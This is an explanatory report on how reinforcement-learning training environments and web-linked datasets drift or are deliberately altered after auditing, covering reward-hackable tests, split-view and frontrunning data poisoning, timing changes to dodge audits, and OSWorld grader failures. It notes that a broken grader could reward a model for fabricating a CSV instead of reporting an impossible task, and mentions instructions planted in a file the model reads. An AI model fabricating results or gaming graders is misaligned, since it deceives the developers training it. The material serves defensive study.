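# Training environments that change after passing audit

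## What an audit of a training environment certifies, and how the environment can change afterwards

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a program grades the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A *training environment* consists of the tasks, the tools and software the model works with, and the *grader*, the code or model that turns an attempt into a reward. AI developers build some environments themselves and buy others. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 companies that sell them. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at labs and suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that contracts often run to six or seven figures in dollars per quarter.

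A buyer's audit before training shows how an environment behaved at the time of the audit. But many environments install software, download data or call outside services each time they start, so they can behave differently a month later, when the model is training on them. These changes can be accidental or caused by an attacker.

### From a rollout to a weight update

Suppose a supplier sells a coding task in which the model has to fix a small program that converts prices between currencies but rounds some amounts wrongly. Each attempt runs in a new container, an isolated software system with its own files. First, a setup script installs several packages (software libraries) from a public registry and downloads a file of exchange rates from a website. The model then reads the code, runs commands and edits files. When it stops, the grader runs twenty tests and returns a reward of 1 if they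 all pass and 0 otherwise.

A *rollout* is one complete attempt together with its reward. Real coding environments look much like this one. The tasks in *Train What You Deploy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) each consist of a written objective, a container definition and two checking programs. One program confirms that the container starts in the right state. The other enters the container only after the model has finished, and sets the reward. Names for the parts vary. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts a public collection of environments, uses "taskset" for the collection of tasks with their tools and rewards, "harness" for the program the model runs in, and "trace" for the record of an attempt.

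The reward affects the weights indirectly. In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, the model attempts the same task several times. In its usual form, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from what it did in that attempt. If two of eight attempts at the currency task pass, the two successes each get an advantage of +1.73 and the six failures each get −0.58.

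If a fault in the environment gives one of the six wrong patches a reward of 1, that patch's advantage moves from −0.58 to +1.29, so training makes it more likely instead of less. The wrong reward also changes what the model learns from the other seven attempts, because the advantage of the two real successes drops to +1.29 and that of the five remaining failures falls to −0.77. Faults that affect only some attempts teach the model something false. A fault that makes every attempt fail is less harmful because equal scores carry no signal, as Barber and Denain point out, and the task only wastes computing time. Repairing the environment later does not reverse the update. To do that, the developer has to go back to an earlier saved copy of the weights.

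### What an auditor observes

An *admission audit* is an inspection of an environment, or of a sample of its rollouts, before the environment enters training. Audits vary widely in what they check. Li and colleagues ran all 14,601 of their environment instances before training and marked 6.9% as invalid, mostly because the container failed the check of its starting state. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) tested for stability in *SWE-rebench V2*, a large collection of coding tasks. They ran each candidate task three times and kept it only if the test results stayed the same, which reduced 33,049 tasks to 32,079.

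Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked instead for tasks whose tests accept a wrong solution. Rajan had a language model write patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem, then compared the behaviour of each passing patch with that of the known correct one. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of 49 tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct one. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure for the same tasks was 57.8%. An audit result therefore depends on the auditor's method, and it can go out of date simply because the model in training has become better at finding weaknesses than the model that did the audit.

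Dependence on the date is a separate matter. An auditor who runs the currency task fifty times sees the package versions that the registry supplied that day, the exchange rates that the website supplied that day, and the tests as they behave under that day's date. It helps to write the environment's response as a probability distribution:

P(o, r | a, F, X, t, n)

Here o is the output that the model sees, r the reward, a the model's actions, F the files in the container after setup, X the state of everything outside the container that the environment consults, t the time, and n the number of rollouts so far. The audit samples this distribution at one setting of F, X, t and n, while training samples it at others. At least t and n always differ, so the audit's results hold for training only if the environment's response does not depend on whatever has changed.

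Security engineers call this problem a *time-of-check to time-of-use gap*, an interval between inspecting something and relying on it, during which it can change. In the textbook case, a program checks that a user may write to a file, and an attacker swaps the file before the program writes. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studied the same flaw in language-model agents, which may read a file or a web page, plan around it, and act after it has changed. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the combined defences in *Mind the Gap* lowered the share of executed runs with such flaws from 12% to 8% on a set of 66 tasks. One of the defences removes the interval by merging the check and the action into a single step.

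For a training environment, the gap can last weeks, and the people who checked are often not the people running the training. Li and colleagues close part of the gap in the same way, by repeating the starting-state check at the beginning of every rollout and discarding the attempt if it fails. This shortens the gap to the length of a rollout for whatever the check covers. The check would catch a missing exchange-rate file in the currency task, but whether it would catch a file with two wrong rates depends on how closely it examines the file's contents.

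The longest gap arises when developers stop auditing an environment once they admit it. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, describe a run in which auditing continued. They audited their environments before launch and then every one to three days, with each round covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions across 147 environments. They looked for impossible event sequences, high error rates, suspicious text in commands and outputs, and clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. They also reconstructed the three best sessions of each environment, by hand or by script, to see what had earned the reward. During the run they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. The fixes improved the environments, but after each one, later rollouts came from a version that the audit before launch had not covered.

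### Four routes of change

*Remote content.* The currency task downloads its exchange rates from a website, so whoever controls the address decides what data the task receives. The publisher may correct a figure or add a column that the program cannot read. The domain may lapse and pass to a new owner. A hostile server can also send the original file to the auditor's network and an altered one to the training cluster. Task descriptions that link to outside pages carry the same risk. Badertdinov and colleagues found descriptions with links whose content may change or disappear.

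*Updated dependencies.* If the setup script requests a package by name only, the installer usually fetches the newest compatible version. A new release of the arithmetic library might round halves differently, and correct patches would start to fail. A malicious release might interfere with the test runner so that every patch passes. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists compromised maintainer accounts and malicious updates to legitimate packages among the ways hostile code can enter the place where an agent runs. The usual remedy is pinning, which fixes each dependency to one exact version. The packages those dependencies install must be pinned too.

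*Activation by time or count.* Code present at the audit can contain a condition that becomes true only later. For example, an installed package might behave normally until 1 March and then alter the test results. This often happens by accident in ordinary software, as when a security certificate expires or a test written in 2026 assumes that the current year is 2026. Triggering on a count is harder than triggering on a date, because the container starts fresh for each rollout, which resets any counter inside it. A trigger set for the five-thousandth rollout has to get the count from outside the container, such as from a remote server, a shared storage folder, or a rollout number that the training system passes in.

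*Graders that read outside state.* Suppose one of the twenty tests compares the program's output with today's rate from a web service. The same patch can then score 1 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday. Scores can also change when the grader uses a language model as a judge, since the company that provides the model may update it under the same name. This kind of change is hard for a reviewer to notice in a transcript, because the model's work looks exactly as it did during the audit and only the final score differs.

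File comparison can detect changes made through some of these routes but not others. A new package version or exchange-rate file changes F, the files in the container, so anyone who kept a record of the audited files can detect the difference. With a date trigger or a grader that consults a web service, only X, t or n changes, so a file comparison finds no difference. Remote content becomes part of F if the setup script downloads it, but not if the model opens it as a page during the task.

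Packaging the whole task in advance addresses much of the first group. Badertdinov and colleagues store each task as a container image, a saved template that already includes the required packages, so the tests don't need to install anything from the network. They warn that tasks can still drift, because package registries, system packages and network resources may change or vanish. Zarov and colleagues could not always cut off the network, because setup in some of their environments copies code repositories and installs dependencies. They allowed broader access during setup where a task needed it and tightened the rules before the model's first command. This restricts what the model can fetch, but altered packages and files can still enter during setup.

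### Attack and drift

*Drift* is a change in an environment's behaviour that nobody intended as an attack. It can affect training in the same way as an attack. If a wrong patch earns a reward of 1, the update pushes the model towards that patch, whether an attacker or a careless maintainer caused the mistake. Drift and attacks also both void the audit, because the auditor's findings describe an environment that no longer exists. Even a well-meant repair voids the audit until someone inspects the repaired version.

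Deliberate changes can be harder to detect than accidental drift, which tends to affect every rollout after a certain date and often causes error messages or a sudden fall in scores. An attacker can wait until the audit is over, alter one rollout in a thousand, and keep average scores the same. Checks like those in *Avalon-M1*, which look for errors and clusters of equal scores, should be good at finding drift but much weaker against an attacker who knows what the checks look for.

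Someone other than the supplier could also be the attacker. In the currency task, it could be the maintainer of one of the packages, someone who has stolen that maintainer's password, or the new owner of the website with the exchange rates. One such change may reach several developers at once. Barber and Denain found that suppliers sell some environments to more than one lab, and that exclusive rights cost roughly four to five times as much.

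### Three guarantees

A developer who wants to keep relying on an audit after it is finished can seek different kinds of assurance, and can easily mistake the kind they got for another.

*Every rollout starts from the files that the auditor inspected.* A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, makes this easy to check. The result depends on when the reference record was made. Zarov and colleagues compare the software tools and graded inputs in each container with a baseline from setup. This reveals tampering by the model during the attempt, but it would miss a package that changed before setup, because the changed package would be part of the baseline.

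*The environment behaves as it did at the audit.* Given the same actions by the model, it returns the same outputs and rewards, apart from chance variation. In the currency task, identical files don't guarantee this, because the date and the web service can still alter the result. Repeated runs are evidence of it but can't prove it, since the trigger may be a date that has not arrived. A developer can get more assurance by removing such inputs, which means cutting network access, fixing the clock and keeping no counter that outlives the container. It also helps to keep a *frozen copy*, the exact environment that the auditor inspected, and compare later behaviour with it. If both copies read today's date, a date trigger fires in both and their results still match, so the developer also needs the results recorded at the audit.

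*The exposure is bounded with a stated probability.* An *altered rollout* is one whose content or reward differs from what the audited environment would have produced, and *exposure* is the number of altered rollouts that reach training before anyone detects the change. This guarantee accepts that change may happen and limits the damage. It has the form

P(exposure ≤ K) ≥ 1 − δ

where K is the largest tolerable number of altered rollouts and δ the accepted risk of exceeding it. A developer might want at most 500 altered rollouts with 95% probability. Whether that is achievable depends on how many rollouts the developer samples and how soon. It depends just as much on whether an inspector recognises an altered rollout on seeing one. If the inspector would miss it, no amount of sampling makes the bound true.

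### The public evidence

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a supplier deliberately switching a training environment after a customer had audited it. The nearest reports describe other problems. *Avalon-M1* catalogues leaks, broken tasks and weak graders in its training environments, not changes made to evade inspection. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) calls the environments that vendors supply to Chinese labs unreliable and describes a plan to place auditors inside the labs, but the problems it reports are also flaws, not deliberate changes. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that security incidents at three developers had one outside company in common, but those incidents occurred in evaluations of models, not in training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich,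 Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, deals with poisoned datasets and model checkpoints.

The absence of a known case is weak evidence of how often switching happens. Barber and Denain describe a market that still operates largely in private. A lab that caught a supplier would have commercial reasons to resolve the matter privately, and a subtle switch could be mistaken for one of hundreds of ordinary bugs. Suppliers that cheat risk losing repeat contracts, so an attack through something they depend on seems more likely than fraud by the suppliers themselves, though nobody has published figures that would settle this.

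The available evidence therefore comes from related fields: image datasets whose web links later led to different content, benchmarks that rely on live websites, software packages that became malicious in an update, and laboratory experiments with poisoned training. Each lacks some feature of the training case. The datasets and packages involve no reward, the benchmarks score a model without changing its weights, and in the experiments the researchers planted the poison themselves.

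## Web links whose content changed: the 2023 dataset poisoning study

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) was the first careful demonstration that AI training data can change after curation. It concerned collections of captioned images, which developers use to train image generators and classifiers. The maintainers of many such collections publish only a table of web addresses with a caption for each, and anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from the original websites. The paper showed that a stranger with a small budget could take over some of those addresses and decide what later downloaders receive.

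Maintainers publish indexes because images are expensive to store and copying them raises copyright and privacy problems. One such index, LAION-5B, has five billion entries, and the images it links to fill several hundred terabytes. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) describes the same arrangement for CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. Its curators released a download script and a table of web addresses, captions and image hashes, so every user has to scrape the web again.

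Each entry in an index fixes only an address and a caption, and the owner of the website decides which image the address returns. Copies of the index stay identical for years after the release, but the images they link to can change. If the maintainer collected an image at time t and a user downloads it at a later time t′, the maintainer's filtering and captions apply to the image at t, but the model trains on the image at t′. This time-of-check to time-of-use gap can last for years.

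### Split-view poisoning

Carlini and colleagues call their first attack *split-view poisoning*, because the maintainer and the downloader see different content at the same address. An attacker could do this by breaking into a website, but Carlini and colleagues studied a cheaper method, buying expired domain names. Domain names are leased, so when an owner stops paying, the name expires, and whoever registers it next controls every address under it. The buyer doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every later download will fetch whatever the buyer has put there. The buyer can't change the captions, because they are stored in the index.

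To find out how much of a dataset an attacker could buy, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also listed it for sale. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated what share of each dataset $1,000 would buy. The table gives the results for eight of the ten datasets.

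| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | no figure |
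| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of any of the ten datasets. That is about 40,000 images for LAION-400M, far more than an attack on a single picture needs. The authors chose ten pictures, replaced 1,000 images for each one in their own copy of the dataset, and trained a model on that copy. The model misclassified six of the ten pictures in the way the authors intended.

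Old datasets are the easiest to poison by buying expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M came out during the study, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the domains they visited early had expired by then. For a downloader, the date that matters is therefore when somebody last checked the content, which may be long before publication.

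The attack matters only if people still download from these indexes. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests that arrived, answering each image request with a "not found" error. To separate dataset downloads from ordinary web traffic, they counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and if those images made up at least half of its requests there. By this measure, more than 800 downloads in six months would have been open to poisoning. Most visitors requested the images in index order. Download times ranged from hours to weeks.

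The researchers also checked whether anyone had already carried out the attack by looking for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In CC-3M they found one, which belonged to a domain reseller who returned an advertisement in place of every picture. In LAION-400M they found 183 million images that had changed noticeably within nine months, and nothing malicious in the few thousand domains they sampled. They found no evidence of a real attack, but a few thousand hostile changes would be hard to spot among 183 million ordinary ones.

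### Frontrunning poisoning and predictable timing

Volunteers undo most vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, so an attacker usually can't keep a page changed for long. But developers train on snapshots, or "dumps", rather than the live site. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, publishes these on a schedule. If a bad edit is present when the snapshot program reads the page, it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the site a minute later. Carlini and colleagues use the term *frontrunning poisoning* for deliberately timing a malicious edit so that the snapshot includes it.

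The attacker has to know when the program will read a particular article. In 2022 the English Wikipedia dumps began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, each reading its block of articles in order of their identification numbers, at a pace that hardly varied from one dump to the next. Wikimedia published the starting times live. The reading time of article i is then easy to estimate:

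t̂(i) = t₀ + (t_prev(i) − t₀_prev)

Here t₀ is the start of the current dump, t₀_prev is the start of the previous one, and t_prev(i) is the time at which the previous dump reached the article. If the previous dump reached the article 7 hours and 20 minutes after starting, the attacker expects the same delay in the current one. The attacker can estimate t_prev(i) from the public edit history, because the previous dump includes edits made before it reached the article and omits those made after. Most predictions were accurate to within about half an hour.

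An edit made too late misses the snapshot, and one made too early gives volunteers time to remove it. From 18 months of edit history, the authors estimated that about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. They then calculated, for each shift a of the attacker's timing, the share of edits that would end up in the dump:

A(a) = average over articles of S(i, a) × B(i, a)

S is the probability that an edit made at t̂(i) + a survives until the latest time the program could have read the article. B is 1 if the edit comes no later than the earliest such time, and 0 otherwise. With the best choice of a, the result for English was 6.5%. For other languages it ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, largely because smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and have more predictable schedules.

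The researchers didn't edit Wikipedia, so these figures come from a model, which assumes that the attacker faces no IP bans or edit limits. They don't expect anyone to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia. For an attacker targeting a few articles, the figure is more useful as the average chance that a single well-timed edit succeeds, about one in fifteen. The attacker can also try again at the next dump.

It is less clear how much this matters for current language models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training corpus. They studied an attacker who knows nothing about collection times and posts comments on a very large number of web pages. In a sample of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. When the researchers replaced comments in saved copies of such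 pages with their own text, 71.9% of it survived text extraction, and 5.5% of that passed the quality filters. Multiplying these three rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents in the corpus. An attacker who can predict the collection time needs far fewer.

An attacker who knows when an audit will happen can restore the original content beforehand, just as one who knows when data will be collected can alter the content in time for collection. Suppose a developer inspects the currency task every Monday morning. Whoever controls the exchange-rate website can serve the original file on Monday mornings and an altered one for the rest of the week. Inspecting at random times prevents this, provided the inspector's requests are indistinguishable from training requests.

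### Random order, delay and published hashes

Carlini and colleagues suggest countering frontrunning by reading the articles in random order over a longer period. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism. If the snapshot takes 24 hours and the attacker can't tell when it will reach an article, an edit that lasts 2.5 hours has about a 10% chance of being captured. This assumes the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit.

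A delay works better. The snapshot program would copy each article, hold the copy for a day, apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime, and then release it. In the study's data, extending the review window from five minutes to a day raised the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The remaining 10% would tend to be on pages that few people watch, or to be too subtle for a human reader to notice. A delay also doesn't protect against a purchased domain, which has no moderators and whose buyer can wait as long as necessary.

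In January 2026, Wikimedia cut its dump schedule from two a month to one and published a new kind of export alongside the old, though for reasons other than poisoning (Wikimedia, 2026). An attacker now has half as many opportunities to poison a dump, but they are no harder to predict. The file of current article text that many users rely on still comes from the old system. The new export draws on a table of page revisions that Wikimedia updates daily, so the 6.5% estimate, which depends on the old system reading articles one by one, doesn't apply to the new export.

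Each new export also comes with a list of SHA-256 hashes, an addition a developer describes in Wikimedia's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). Users can check the hashes to confirm that a file arrived intact, but not to detect vandalism that was in an article when the export ran, because the hash covers the vandalised text too. Hash lists can also be faulty. In a Wikimedia (2025) bug report, a user found that one checksum file for the September 2025 English dump was 476 bytes long, compared with 124 kilobytes the previous month.

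Hashes are the main defence against split-view poisoning. The maintainer computes a hash of each image when collecting it and publishes the hash in the index. The downloader then hashes each downloaded image and discards it if the two hashes differ. If the maintainer recorded the hash before any attack and the index is genuine, the downloader will discard any replaced image.

The hash check also rejects images with harmless edits. Websites resize pictures, compress them again or upload sharper versions, and any of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had kept the original CC-3M images from 2018 and downloaded the images again from the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the images still available, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

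A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of the images. But attackers can defeat it by constructing a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

### What maintainers did, and how the links have aged

The researchers told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem, and six of the datasets now include SHA-256 hashes of the images. They also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

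However, *img2dataset* checks images against published hashes only if the user asks, according to its page on PyPI (the main public registry of Python packages). By default, it only computes and saves a hash of every image. The page recommends checking to people who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images are still good. Carlini and colleagues report that LAION-400M's maintainers made hashes optional for a similar reason, since many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one.

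Optional checks have worked poorly. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes before the study, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. One version of LAION-5B had hashes of the addresses and captions, but these could not detect changes to the images. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

Peer reviewers objected that the attack reveals no new weakness because it works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked such checks. The reviewers are right that the remedy was old, but the download scripts suggest that people skip it, and they have a reason to, since applying it means losing 62% of the available data.

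Later studies show how quickly the links decay. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), researchers could still download 98.3 million of the 128 million images in the medium-sized version of CommonPool. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that by June 2024 only half the documents in OBELICS, a collection of web pages with pictures, still had all their images.

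A working link can also return the wrong content. *Theia* (2026) rebuilt an image collection and had to guard against error pages disguised as image files. It replaced each failed link with another from the index until it had 100,000 pictures, which preserves the dataset's size but changes its contents.

Sometimes a link still works but its label is no longer true. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports a check of 50 websites from collections of fraudulent and spam text messages, nearly all of which were now harmless. Security companies sometimes redirect such addresses to a safe server, so a researcher who downloads the page today may analyse the safe server's content under the label "phishing". These studies describe ordinary drift and report no deliberate poisoning, but the drift is common enough to make a missing or altered file look unremarkable.

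### A file that the environment downloads for every rollout

The setup script in the currency task works like an index with one entry, the address of the exchange-rate file. The script can stay the same for a year while the file changes, and a developer who hashes only the script will not detect the change.

The tests correspond to the captions, since the website's owner can't edit them. How much this protects the environment depends on where the expected answers come from. If they are written into the tests, an altered rates file will mostly make correct patches fail. If the grader calculates them from the downloaded file, the owner can influence the reward as well. For example, the owner could set every exchange rate to 1. Converting a price would then never require rounding, so the program would pass all twenty tests with its rounding fault still in place.

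A single link also matters more in the currency task than in an image dataset, because every rollout depends on the same address. In the datasets, $60 would have bought control of only one image in ten thousand.

The biggest difference between poisoning a dataset and changing a file used by a training environment is timing. A team that downloaded LAION-400M before an attacker bought a domain has clean copies of that domain's images, and later changes to the website can't affect them. An environment that downloads its file for every rollout may fetch it thousands of times over several weeks, and the file can change halfway through. If four of eight attempts at a task start before the change and four after, the training algorithm compares rewards earned under different conditions.

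The attacker also doesn't need to predict a collection time, because almost any hour during the run will work. At 200 rollouts an hour, an altered file that stays up for 2.5 hours reaches 500 rollouts. But a brief change has a limited effect here, whereas an edit captured in a Wikipedia dump remains in every copy of that dump.

The website's owner can also learn from repeated downloads. Carlini and colleagues could recognise dataset downloads from the pattern of requests in their server logs alone. The owner of the exchange-rate site could likewise see fifty requests during the audit and thousands once training starts, and wait for the increase before changing anything.

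The obstacles that keep dataset maintainers from storing copies are much smaller for an environment. A rates file takes up a few kilobytes. Unless its licence forbids copying, the developer can save the file at the audit and give every rollout that copy, so the task no longer depends on the website.

If the developer keeps downloading the file and only checks its hash, false alarms are more disruptive than they are for images. A dataset user who rejects a resized picture loses one example out of millions, but if the exchange-rate site adds a blank line to its file, every rollout of the task stops. That is still better than training on wrong rewards, but people are tempted to switch the check off when stoppages are frequent.

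Hashing the exchange rates after reading them from the file can reduce false alarms, because a change in layout no longer changes the hash. Files with different hashes can yield the same content. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in a dataset of pictures generated from Android apps, 15.6% of the pictures were duplicates even though no two app files had the same hash. In the currency task, however, the model can open the raw file, so an attacker could add a comment line with instructions for it without changing the hash of the rates. The hash therefore has to cover everything that the model or the grader can read.

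A hash check also requires knowing the right content in advance, which is possible for a file of last month's rates but not for a service that returns today's rate, or for the live websites that some agent tasks use. For a rate service, it would be more practical for the developer to collect the day's rates, compare them with a second source, and release them to the rollouts a day later as a dated file with its own hash.

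## OSWorld: tasks and graders that depend on live websites

OSWorld is a collection of 369 tasks in which a model operates a desktop computer. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released it as a benchmark in April 2024 and now presents it as a basis for both evaluation and learning. Its public history shows in unusual detail how graded tasks go out of date. Each task comes with a program that scores the model's work, and if the task uses a live website, a change to that site can alter the task, the score or both.

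Each task starts in an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine with internet access. A setup script downloads the task's files and opens the right applications. The model receives an instruction, such as to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation, and writes Python code to move the mouse and press keys. When it finishes, the grader inspects the final state of the machine, such as a saved file or the page open in the browser, and may compare it with a stored reference answer. Epoch AI, which reviewed the whole benchmark, notes that the grader does not check the steps the model took. About 8% of the tasks are impossible by design, and the model passes those by reporting that they can't be done.

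XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that the team spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before release and hundreds more on maintenance afterwards. Outside institutions still reported about 300 problems. Around ten people spent two months fixing them, and the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, came out in July 2025, 15 months after the original. Many of the problems, including ambiguous instructions and graders that rejected valid solutions, had been there from the start. Others appeared only after the audit, because the websites changed.

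### Five failures

XLANG Lab describes what broke but doesn't report whether each failure raised or lowered scores, so the effects in the table are inferred from how the graders work.

| Failure | What changed | Likely effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Websites redesigned their pages | The page, which left the grader looking for elements that had moved | Too low for correct work |
| speedtest.net deleted its CSV export | The task, which became impossible as written | Too low for an honest attempt, possibly too high for a fabricated file |
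| Sites began to demand CAPTCHAs | Access to the task | Too low for the attempts that met one |
| Booking dates passed | The task, and any reference answer tied to a date | Too low |
| Google Drive blocked downloads | The supply of starting files and reference answers | Too low, or no score at all |

Epoch AI gives an example of a grader that a website redesign would break. The task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York for two adults next weekend on TripAdvisor. The grader finds parts of the results page by their absolute XPath, a route through the page's nested structure such as "second block of the body, first block inside that, third line". If TripAdvisor added a banner at the top, the second block would become the third. The route would then lead to the wrong element or to none, and a model that found the right hotel would score 0. Epoch AI says such a change would make the task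 unsolvable, but doesn't report that one has happened.

XLANG Lab repaired several graders of this kind by making them check the page's web address instead of its structure. Addresses tend to last longer than layouts, but they change too. Apple, for example, changed the address parameters of its product comparison page. The team also made some address checks approximate, which lets correct work pass after a small change but risks accepting a similar but wrong page.

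After speedtest.net removed its export button, the correct response was to report that the task was impossible, but the grader still required a file. A model that reported the problem would score 0, while one that invented plausible measurements and saved them as a CSV might score 1, depending on how closely the grader checked the contents. This distorts one of 369 scores on the benchmark, but it could do more damage in reinforcement learning, where it would reward fabrication every time the task came up.

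Whether a site shows a CAPTCHA can depend on who is visiting. XLANG Lab also found that some sites blocked its IP addresses and that NBA.com restricted access by location. Thousands of visits from a training cluster may trigger a block that an auditor never sees in a few visits from an office. If a site blocks three of eight attempts at the same task, the training algorithm treats those three as worse, regardless of what the model did. The team's remedies included proxies, a fixed IP address for tasks that needed human verification, and less protected websites, such as Ticketek in place of SeatGeek.

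XLANG Lab postponed the problem of expired bookings by extending the booking windows from four months to eight or more. It also improved the handling of relative dates such as "next month", but a grader can interpret these only by checking the current date. If an attempt starts late on 31 January and the grader runs just after midnight, the grader will check for March even though the model correctly searched for cars in February.

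The Google Drive failure was an accidental case of activation by count. XLANG Lab stored the starting files and reference answers on Google Drive, and when there were too many downloads, Google temporarily blocked them for everyone. Each virtual machine started fresh, but the download count persisted on Google's servers, so one team's heavy use could break the tasks for another team that had changed nothing. XLANG Lab has since moved the files to Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models.

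### How often the verdict is wrong

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed every attempt, and two groups of people reviewed 104, including all those the models disagreed on. The paper concluded that 15.3% of the attempts had been wrongly marked as failures (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases a grader had rejected valid work, and in 7 the task was broken.

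Live websites caused five of those seven broken tasks. All five came from AssistantBench, a set of questions about the open web, where they made up more than a fifth of the 23 failures examined. The agents had run into dead search engines and CAPTCHAs. In the repaired version of OSWorld, ten of the 57 failure verdicts were wrong, but eight of those were for valid solutions that the grader had not allowed for. The other two came from a task that was impossible on the virtual machine supplied. Drift therefore seems to explain most wrong verdicts when the whole task takes place on the open web, but few in a mostly offline collection like OSWorld.

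Almost all the known errors make the reward too low, but this may reflect how people find them. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so they could not have found an undeserved pass. Bug reports probably have a similar bias, since teams have a reason to investigate points their agent wrongly loses but not points it wrongly gains. XLANG Lab says that most people who noticed a problem had no incentive to report it, and that some modified tasks to get higher scores. For a developer who trains on such tasks, undeserved passes are a bigger concern than undeserved failures, because training reinforces the behaviour that earned the pass.

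### Repairs also change the environment

The July 2025 update replaced the tasks at the same web addresses. XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the graders and edited instructions only when necessary. Epoch AI found that the update changed most instructions as well as most graders, and that about another 10% of the instructions changed afterward. Anyone who audited OSWorld in June 2025 and downloaded it by name in August would have trained on tasks they had not inspected.

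Good repairs can also be mistaken for learning. If a grader stops rejecting correct work, the average reward rises even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. Epoch AI makes this point about comparisons between models tested at different times, and it also applies to a reward curve that spans a repair. To distinguish repairs from learning, a developer needs to know which tasks changed. XLANG Lab's public log of its fixes helps, as does pinning the collection to one version and re-auditing the changed tasks before moving to the next.

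Errors in the tasks also account for a growing share of failures as models improve. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks had serious errors. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduces XLANG Lab's successor to the benchmark, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. If every faulty task caused a failure, these errors would account for about 60% of that model's failures. That is an upper limit, since some of the faulty graders are too lenient.

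### Graders that read outside state

When a grader consults a live source, the source can change between the model's reading and the grader's, even within a single attempt. This time-of-check to time-of-use gap is more likely to affect scores in longer tasks. Suppose the currency task asked the model to report today's exchange rate. The model reads the rate at 14:00 and finishes at 14:20, when the grader fetches the rate again. If the rate has changed, the answer scores 0 even though it was correct when the model read the rate.

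Storing the reference answer removes that gap but creates a longer one, because the website can change after the answer is recorded. *Web$hell* (2026) tested agents on WebWalkerQA, a set of questions answered by navigating websites, but first had to drop every question whose source page had disappeared or no longer contained the evidence for the stored answer. This left 420 questions. Both gaps close only if the reference answer and the page that the model reads come from the same saved copy.

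The outside source can also be a language model. Developers use models as judges when code can't easily score the work, for instance to decide whether an email is suitable for its recipient. If the provider updates the model, the same work can get a different score, a problem often called judge drift.

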